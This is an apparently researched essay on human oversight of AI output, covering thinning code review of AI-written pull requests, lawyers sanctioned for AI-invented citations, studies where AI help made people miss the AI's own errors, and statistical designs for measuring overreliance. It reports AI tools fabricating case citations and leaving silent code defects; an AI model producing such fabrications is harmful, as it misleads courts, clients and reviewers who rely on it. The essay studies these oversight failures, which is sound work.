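Human review grew more slowly than the number of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages in the table refer to the same months, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

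Reviewers may approve code without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong, so these figures don't prove that they became careless. They also didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The company kept up with the rise in volume mostly by giving a smaller share of its pull requests a full human review. Those reviews were slower in 2026 than before the rise.

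The study doesn't report who reviewed what, so it doesn't show whether the most knowledgeable reviewers became the bottleneck. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite, found that AI concentrated maintenance work on a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. At this company, the number of reviewers grew, possibly because less experienced people began reviewing, but that is a guess.

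### What a flat revert rate can hide

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. One might expect that share to have risen if more faulty code had got through. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, but the merge rate is a poor measure of quality, because more lenient review lets more bad code through and keeps the rate up.

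A team reverts a change only if someone notices a mistake, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. If 4% of merged changes contain a serious mistake, and the team notices half of those and reverts half of the ones it notices, it reverts 1% of changes. If the share with mistakes doubles to 8%, but the team is overworked and notices only a quarter of them, it still reverts 1% when it undoes half of those it notices. Having fewer people look at the code could plausibly both let more mistakes through and reduce the share that gets noticed.

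The flat rate is evidence against a sudden wave of obvious failures, which people would have quickly noticed and undone. It is weak evidence about security holes, rare wrong results, or code that will be hard to change next year. The measure counts pull requests that undo earlier code but doesn't show whether AI wrote that code. A constant rate also means more mistakes in total when volume triples.

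Less reassuringly, He and colleagues estimate that at the usage level of April 2026, AI adoption raised bug-fix pull requests 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers may have used the extra capacity to fix old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones. The researchers can't tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug tracker. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, relative to other changes. But they could match follow-up changes to earlier ones only by author and repository, so they call the result suggestive.

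### Review depth and missed defects

Studies of public code repositories disagree about whether people review AI-written code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code declined, but that could be because the code got longer.

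*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review, and that those from contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster than those from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than human ones, but all five agents' pull requests merged faster on average. The agents may do different kinds of tasks than people do, which makes both the speed and the comments hard to interpret.

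None of these measures shows what the reviewers missed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested this with defects that the researchers controlled. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't expose the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In the three-step model, these people checked (*k*) but failed to recognise the mistake (*d*), and a company's log would record their checks as completed reviews.

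### Invented citations in court

Faulty code can be hard to recognise even for a good programmer, but a lawyer can simply look up whether a court case exists. In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty, a New York case from April 2026, a lawyer filed two briefs with invented citations and said that her usual process included checking citations by hand. The judge didn't believe she had done so here, writing that such a check "would have instantly shown" that they were fake or inaccurate, and fined her $2,500. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces the order.

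The checking rule makes this hard to defend. If a lookup takes two minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, each lookup costs $10. If the only loss is a $2,500 fine, checking a citation is worthwhile when there is more than a 1 in 250 chance that it is invented and the court notices. Checking all the citations in a brief with 60 of them would take two hours, but a lawyer in a hurry can check a sample. In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, another New York case, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief didn't exist. Looking up five at random would have had a 75% chance of exposing at least one, and looking up ten would have had a chance of about 95%.

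Some lawyers mentioned time pressure. The National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* reports that a South Carolina lawyer with forty years' experience drafted a motion hurriedly over a weekend, asked Microsoft's Copilot for supporting cases, and filed them unchecked. The court described his "blind reliance on a technological tool which he did not seem to fully understand". He presumably had enough legal training to look up a case. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a local lawyer in Delaware took responsibility for errors in a filing he said he had received at the last minute, and that the judge fined only the two other lawyers.

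Delegation also left filings unchecked. In a Kansas case described in Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, one lawyer used ChatGPT to help write briefs and three others signed off on them without checking. The judge fined the four a total of $12,000. Perhaps each of the three assumed someone else had checked. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026), an Alabama judge criticised a law firm that paid for AI and encouraged its lawyers to use it, but did not explain how it had enforced any policy on responsible use.

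These explanations come from people who had been caught and had reason to make their conduct look excusable. Lawyers who checked their citations also had deadlines and colleagues, but no judge asked them about their working conditions. The cases therefore show that trained people skip an easy and reliable check, but we can't tell from them how much a deadline or a delegated draft makes this more likely.

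Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions about AI-invented material in court. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 12 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026). Many concern people representing themselves, who accounted for 28 of the 50 most recent decisions in a copy from May 2026, while lawyers accounted for 18.

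The count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many invented cases they removed before filing, or how many nobody noticed. The rise could reflect more use of AI, more vigilant judges, or more people reporting cases to the crowd-sourced database. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, but those rates are for the tools' answers before any lawyer has checked them.

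When a lawyer skips the check, the opposing side and the court have to do it. The judge in Flycatcher awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the false citations.

### Whose mistakes did people catch?

Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, misreads two figures from a study dated 27 October 2026 as a direct measure of how AI help affects the number of mistakes people catch. He says that researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute asked 416 people to catch an AI's mistakes, and that they caught 36.7% alone and 20.6% with AI help.

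Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 answers to 3,957 questions for *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study led by Sampura Research. Some questions asked whether an AI assistant was being deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, while others asked about facts or cultural customs. Three people answered each question without help, three with help from the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three with help from Gemini 3 Flash. Each group's answer was the most common one among its three members.

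The comparison covers the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered by itself, in separate runs that the participants didn't see. Groups without help answered 36.7% of these questions correctly. Groups with Sonnet's help saw up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification, and answered 20.6% correctly. Neither figure measures how often people rejected Sonnet's wrong answers, because the groups without help saw none of its answers and the groups with help may have been shown the correct answer as one of the options.

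Converting the paper's percentages to 1,000 questions shows why overall accuracy hardly changed:

| Correct group answers per 1,000 questions | Without help | With Sonnet's help |
|---|---|---|
| Where Sonnet alone was wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Where Sonnet alone was right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| All questions | 625 | 617 |

Gemini's help produced a similar pattern. Gemini split a question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini alone got wrong, while overall accuracy was 64.5%.

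Another result comes closer to measuring overreliance. When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. They couldn't see the ranking, so either something else, such as the justifications, led them to the same wrong answer as Sonnet, or these questions misled people and AI alike.

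Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of answers in separate studies, not in one randomised experiment. They can't establish that participants were assigned to the studies at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also don't know how many participants searched the web. On two of the eight sets of questions, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped people. Some answers marked wrong may have been right, since the researchers found debatable answer keys when they looked at individual questions. There is fairly strong evidence that people with AI help make more of the AI's own mistakes, but it is uncertain how much of the 16-point drop the help caused.

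### When a second AI does the checking

Companies can relieve overloaded reviewers by having another AI review the work first. Suppose a human reviewer alone catches 60 of 100 mistakes and an AI reviewer catches 50. If their misses are unrelated, adding the AI halves the number of mistakes that get through, from 40 to 20. Even if the person then becomes less careful, fewer mistakes get through than before as long as the person still catches more than 20% of them. But if the AI catches only mistakes that the person would have caught anyway, 40 still get through when the person stays careful, and 50 get through if the person relies on the AI and stops reading.

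The AI reviewer can also introduce mistakes. If it wrongly objects to 90 pieces of correct work, and a hurried author accepts one in ten of these objections and breaks something each time, the review adds nine mistakes. Dismissing the other 81 objections also takes up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

Shi and colleagues' data suggest that AI systems share many of their mistakes. On the questions kept for testing, Sonnet alone was right 67.0% of the time. Always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have raised this to 74.9%, and doing the same with Sonnet and the unaided human groups would have raised it to 79.1%. Gemini therefore had the right answer to about 24% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and the human groups to about 37%, even though the groups were less accurate overall. But no real reviewer can always choose the better answer. The researchers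 tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence scores and answer sources. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the results were on average 0.3 percentage points worse than the better single source.

AI help can also lead people to mistakes that the AI didn't make. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was related in a certain way to those of two other Danes. Gemini's final answer was right, but the three people given the question saw only Gemini's smaller questions, some with answers filled in. Each person started from a different filled-in answer and reached a different wrong director.

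The lawyer in the Flycatcher case put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). If an AI can't look up cases, repeating its review adds little and doesn't replace that decisive check.

At the software company, AI reviewers may have caught many of the mistakes that people used to catch, which would help explain the flat revert rate. He and colleagues didn't measure what the AI reviewers found or missed. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) looks at pull requests that GitHub's Copilot reviewed. At any given time, those written by people were about 4% more likely to be merged than pull requests without a Copilot review, while those written by bots were about 21% less likely. The paper treats merging as a sign of quality, but a merge shows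 only that the change passed a check, which may have missed mistakes.

An AI can also reduce the work of checking without giving a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence but not the AI's conclusion. For a legal brief, software could look up each cited case in a court database, open it or report that it wasn't found, and leave the lawyer to judge whether the case supports the argument.

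## How studies can tell the three influences apart

Suppose a law firm introduces software that looks up every cited case. The share of wrong citations that its experienced lawyers miss then falls by 20 percentage points, a statistically significant drop (standard error 8 points, p = 0.01). Among its trainees the share falls by 12 points, which is not significant (standard error 8 points, p = 0.13). These results give little evidence that the software helps experienced lawyers more, because the two drops differ by only 8 points, with a standard error of √(8² + 8²), or about 11 points. If the software helped both groups equally, chance would still produce a gap at least that large nearly half the time.

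Statisticians call a difference between two effects an interaction. Calling expertise, a deadline or effort a moderator means claiming an interaction, so researchers need to test the difference itself. Many instead rely on one effect being significant and the other not. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviews 513 articles from five leading journals. Researchers tested the difference correctly in 78 of them and made this mistake in 79.

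The pathology experiment shows how easily this happens. Rosbach and colleagues found no clear evidence that the AI protected pathologists from the effect of the countdown. The countdown seemed to lower accuracy when the pathologists worked alone but not when they had the AI, yet a direct test of that difference gave p = 0.46. The averages suggest the AI reduced the countdown's harm by about 1.3 points, with an interval of roughly −2 to 5. Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's figure had more weight under the countdown, but they fitted a separate model for each condition and didn't test the difference between them.

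### Points, shares and odds

In the mammography experiment, accuracy was 59.9 points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones for inexperienced readers, and 36.8 points lower for very experienced readers. The abstract by Dratsch and colleagues reports a separate test of each group's drop, but it directly compares the groups only on how far wrong suggestions pulled their ratings. The averages and standard deviations allow a rough test of the 23-point difference between the drops. Even under the least favourable assumption about how each reader's two scores are related, p is about 0.03, so the difference is probably real.

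Its size depends on the scale. Inexperienced readers' odds of being right were 3.9 with right suggestions (79.7 divided by 20.3) and 0.25 with wrong ones, a ratio of about 16. For very experienced readers, the ratio was about 5.6. The table shows these results beside those of the Swedish ear study, which compares people's accuracy when working alone with their accuracy when given wrong advice.

| Group | Accuracy | Points lost | Share of right answers lost | Odds ratio |
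|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% to 19.8% | 59.9 | 75% | 16 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% to 45.5% | 36.8 | 45% | 5.6 |
| Medical students, ear study | 35% to 17% | 18 | 51% | 2.6 |
| Doctors with 11 years or more, ear study | 56% to 36% | 20 | 36% | 2.3 |

The inexperienced radiologists did worse on every scale. In the ear study, the doctors lost more points but the students lost a larger share of their right answers, so whether wrong advice harms novices more depends on the scale.

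Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, illustrate the problem with simulated data about a mentoring programme. The programme cuts resignations from 46.0% to 32.1% among office workers and from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers. The drop in percentage points is about four times as large for office workers, but the relative drop is larger for remote workers (76% versus 30%). A company that wants to keep as many people as possible should look at percentage points, as should a hospital that wants to know how many wrong diagnoses a tool will cause. A psychologist who wants to know whether experience makes people harder to sway may prefer odds, but has to assume an underlying tendency that odds measure well. Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting both.

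Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If an AI improves novices' work and makes experts' work worse, no rescaling that keeps values in the same order can remove the difference. The mammography result does depend on the scale, but it would disappear only on one where the step from 79.7% to 82.3% is as large as the step from 19.8% to 45.5%, and it is hard to think of a reason to use such a scale.

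### What people would have done without the AI

Imagine a group that scores 80% with right suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. If its members would have scored 30% alone, right suggestions add 50 points and wrong ones take away 10. If they would have scored 70% alone, right suggestions add 10 points and wrong ones take away 50. The difference between right and wrong suggestions is 60 points either way, but the AI can greatly help the first group and greatly harm the second. Without a condition in which people work alone, as in the mammography and annotation experiments, researchers can't tell which kind of group they have.

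The drop can also contain something that has nothing to do with advice:

accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice = gain from right advice + harm from wrong advice + difference in difficulty

The last term is how much better people would have done alone on the cases the AI gets right than on those it gets wrong. This difference can be large. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. They simulated a person and an AI judging each case separately. When the two disagreed, a second person who hadn't seen the AI's answer decided. That second person was right in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but in only 47% of those where it was wrong. People would therefore do worse on the cases the AI gets wrong even if they never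 saw its advice.

Each dataset also includes people working alone, so the gain from right advice can be separated from the harm from wrong advice. Judging by the gaps that Berger and colleagues report, right advice added about 5.5 points to people's accuracy and wrong advice took away about 5.3. Both figures are averages over very different tasks and ways of presenting advice, so they are a poor guide to any one profession.

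### Failing to notice and failing to object

Even with a no-AI condition, an accepted mistake can mean that someone saw nothing wrong or that they had doubts and let it pass. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like spotting a faint tone in noise, can separate the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

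Suppose that every output leaves a reviewer with some degree of suspicion, and that wrong outputs tend to leave more of it than right ones. Sensitivity, written d′ (and unrelated to the *d* of the three-step model), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before rejecting an output. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to calculate such measures. The usual formulas are:

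d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

*c* = −½ · [z(share of wrong outputs rejected) + z(share of right outputs rejected)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell correct output from incorrect output at all, and a positive *c* means they lean towards accepting.

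In this invented example, 20 of 100 outputs are wrong.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted (overreliance rate) | 40% | 40% |
| Right outputs rejected (overcorrection) | 40% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.51 | 1.90 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0 | 0.70 |
| Right verdicts per 100 outputs | 60 | 88 |

The novices can barely tell which outputs are wrong, while the experts can tell quite well but object only when they are very suspicious. If a study reported only the overreliance rate, expertise would seem to make no difference. If the experts objected more readily and brought *c* down to 0, their overreliance rate would fall to 17%. The novices could also reach 17%, but only by rejecting two thirds of the correct outputs.

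The experts shouldn't necessarily change, though. At a *c* of 0 they would also reject 17% of the right outputs, and their right verdicts would fall from 88 to 83. If one output in five is wrong and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best *c* for them is 0.73, which is close to their current one.

In the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who had to type in the right value rejected fewer wrong readings and fewer right ones, which fits a change of criterion. People with a favourable view of AI also rejected fewer of both than sceptics did, but they were less accurate, so they may have been worse at spotting mistakes as well. A change of criterion is only a possible interpretation of the typing result too, because the averages come from a few tables that varied widely in difficulty, and having to look up the right value may also have changed what people noticed.

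Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both quantities and included a no-AI group for comparison. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some participants saw an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time. The recommendations had no detectable effect on overall accuracy or sensitivity, but they made people more willing to say the theme was there. The criterion in this experiment measures that willingness, so it doesn't measure how willing people were to overrule the AI.

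Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible to this shift as novices, but this doesn't follow from their finding that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity and did not differ in criterion. Knowledge could have no effect on the average criterion and still change how far a recommendation moves it. The results section reports no test of that interaction, and the participants were all laypeople.

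Signal detection can't replace a record of who checked. A reviewer who checks everything and rejects 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones has a d′ of 2.93 and a *c* of 0.18. If she gets busy and accepts half of the outputs unread, she rejects 45% of wrong outputs and 2.5% of right ones, so her calculated d′ falls to 1.83 and her *c* rises to 1.04. She seems to have become less able and more lenient, although she judges the outputs she reads just as she did before.

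### Choices that change the answer

Researchers who plant mistakes can show one person a right output and another a wrong output for the same case, so the wrong outputs don't fall on harder cases. But planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and they won't cluster on the cases that people also get wrong, so false confirmation will be rarer than in practice. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI partly to avoid biases that researchers might build into invented predictions. A compromise is to collect real answers from several AI models for each case and randomly show people a right or a wrong one.

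A study's results also depend on how often the AI errs. Frequent mistakes give researchers more data per participant, but they also give participants a reason to be suspicious. If the experts with a d′ of 1.90 always chose the criterion that gave them the most correct verdicts, they would accept 17% of the wrong outputs when half of all outputs were wrong, 41% when one in five were, and 73% when one in 20 were. Experiments with many mistakes may therefore understate the share that people accept when an AI seldom errs. This could apply to the annotation task, where four of the seven scored readings were wrong.

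Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice lets researchers count negative consultations, in which wrong advice turns a correct answer into a wrong one. But it also commits people to a view, which probably changes how they respond to advice when they are in a hurry. Researchers can avoid this by giving everyone some cases with the AI and some without, and rotating the cases so that some people answer each one with the AI and others answer it without. They then learn how much harm wrong advice does on average, but not which answers it changed.

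A countdown gives everyone the same time for each case, which makes the analysis simple. A heavy workload is closer to most jobs, but people then choose what to skip, so researchers have to score the whole session. If they score each case separately, someone who skips three easy cases to get a hard one right will look careless on the easy ones.

Many studies infer how much people checked from how few mistakes they accepted, which overlooks people who check and still miss a mistake. Time spent on the task is a poor substitute for a direct record of checking. In the annotation experiment, it was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation below 0.04). People also spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, so time partly measured how used to the task they were. The software did not record the order of the later tables, which made it impossible to look for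 further effects of this kind. Logs of which sources people opened are a better measure, and recording the order as well takes little effort.

### What researchers can't assign at random

Researchers can randomly assign participants a deadline or a slow source link, but they can't randomly assign expertise. People with 15 years of experience are also older and usually more confident, and they may feel differently about AI. In the annotation experiment, participants aged 35 or over accepted fewer wrong readings than younger ones, although they weren't experts in emissions. Researchers could mistake an age difference like that for an effect of experience.

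A study of expertise has to let the effect of wrong advice vary with age and attitudes, because adding them to a regression in the usual way isn't enough. Rohrer and Arslan show why with 1,000 simulated people in a stress programme. The programme seems to help neurotic people more (an interaction of 0.38), even after controlling for gender (0.33). But in the simulation, gender changes the programme's effect, and neuroticism is only correlated with gender. Once the model lets the programme's effect differ by gender, the interaction with neuroticism disappears (−0.02). Confidence is harder to handle. It may be one of the ways expertise works, so controlling for it could remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

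A hospital deciding who may use a tool only needs to know that doctors with long experience are misled less often. If it also plans to train less experienced doctors, it needs to know why. To find the cause, researchers can randomise part of expertise, for instance by teaching the emissions reporting rules to a random half of the novices.

### Why 28 experts are too few

Suppose a deadline raises the overreliance rate by 25 points among novices and 15 among experts. The average effect is 20 points and the interaction is 10. With *N* people split evenly between the groups and conditions, and a standard deviation of σ within each, the standard errors are:

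average effect: 2σ / √*N*

interaction: 4σ / √*N*

The interaction is half as large and twice as uncertain, so a study needs 16 (4²) times as many people to detect it equally well. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains this calculation and its main assumption, the size of the interaction. The factor is 4 if the two effects are 30 and 10 points, and 1 if they are 40 and 0. When the factor is 16, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If it does detect the interaction, its estimate will be more than three times too large on average, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance in so small a study.

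The statistics blog Data Colada gives a similar example. If 100 people are enough to detect an effect, it takes 800 to show that some condition reduces it by 70%.

The 27 radiologists included 11 who were inexperienced and 5 who were very experienced. If each radiologist's scores with right and wrong suggestions are unrelated, the difference between the two groups' average drops in score from right to wrong suggestions has a standard error of about 7 points. A study of this size can reliably detect a difference of a little over 20 points, but it would miss a true difference of 10 points about three times out of four. Showing each radiologist more mammograms would make the individual scores more precise, but there would still be only five very experienced radiologists.

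Small studies are better at measuring the effect of time pressure, because each participant can work both with and without it, and comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise. The 28 pathologists worked under both conditions, but the paper's figures suggest that its main analysis of accuracy didn't compare each pathologist with themselves. The paper reports 108 degrees of freedom, the number you get by treating the pathologists' 112 averages as if they came from 112 different people.

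A study of this size can still detect large effects and give a range for the others. But a nonsignificant interaction is very weak evidence that no interaction exists.

### A design that would separate them

Participants could work through 50 emissions figures from long company reports, under conditions that vary independently:

| What varies | Easier version | Harder version | Who gets which |
|---|---|---|---|
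| Knowledge | Accountants who prepare emissions reports | People without this experience | Recruitment, but a random half of the second group first takes a lesson on the rules |
| Time | 100 minutes for the session | 50 minutes | Random |
| Verification cost | A link opens the right page | A link opens the report's cover | Random |
| Correction cost | Choose a replacement from a list | Type the figure and a one-sentence reason | Random |

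Participants would find ten of the 50 figures themselves, without an AI reading. Of the 40 readings they would see for the other figures, eight would be wrong. All the readings would come from real AI models. Each figure would appear with no reading for some participants, a correct reading for others and a wrong one for the rest.

The program would open the right page for everybody on ten of the 40 AI readings, including two wrong ones. People who choose to check are probably better at it, so their success rate doesn't show what the others would have noticed. On the other 30 readings, the program would log whether people reached the right page. After ten randomly chosen figures, people would also estimate how likely the figure they had just submitted was to be wrong, which would reveal when they doubted a figure but left it uncorrected.

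The possible explanations then predict different patterns:

| What lets mistakes through | Reaching the right page | d′ when the page is already open | Submitting a figure they doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Perhaps less often | Lower | No clear change |
| Too little time, or too much effort, to check | Less often | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hasty checks | No clear change | Lower | No clear change |
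| Too much effort to correct | No clear change | No clear change | More often |

The main statistical model estimates the chance that someone rejects an AI reading. For the deadline alone, it is:

chance of rejecting = Φ(β₀ + β₁ · wrong + β₂ · deadline + β₃ · wrong · deadline + person + case)

Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, the inverse of z. "Wrong" is ½ for a wrong reading and −½ for a right one, and "deadline" is 1 for the shorter session and 0 for the longer. β₁ is d′ in the longer session, β₃ is the change in d′ that the deadline causes, and β₂ is the change in readiness to reject, which is minus the change in *c*. The person and case terms allow for people who reject often and cases that look suspicious, and the effect of "wrong" should also be free to vary between people and cases. A pooled model is necessary because z is infinite for anyone who rejects all eight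 wrong readings.

The model includes the same pair of terms for knowledge and the two costs as for the deadline, and includes them for age and attitudes as controls. Adding the product wrong · deadline · novice tests whether a deadline lowers novices' sensitivity more than experts'. A separate model compares the final figures people submit when given no reading, a right one or a wrong one, to separate the help from right readings from the harm from wrong ones. The researchers should report this model's results in percentage points and in odds.

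The required number of people follows from the formulas above. Each person judges six wrong readings for which the page isn't already open, so the overreliance rate might vary between people with a standard deviation of 27 points. For an 80% chance of success, the study would need about:

- 230 people to detect that the deadline raises overreliance by 10 points
- 910 people to detect that it does so by 10 points more among novices than among experts
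- 3,700 people if that difference is only 5 points

These totals assume equal numbers of novices and experts. With 100 accountants and 800 novices, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. Giving each person four times as many wrong readings would lower the standard deviation only to about 20 points, because people would still differ from one another. Researchers could recruit fewer participants by having everyone work under both time limits, but people might keep hurrying after the short session.

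All of this depends on guesses about how much people vary. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* shows how to try out these guesses before recruiting anyone, by generating many artificial datasets, fitting the model to each, and counting how often the interaction is detected.
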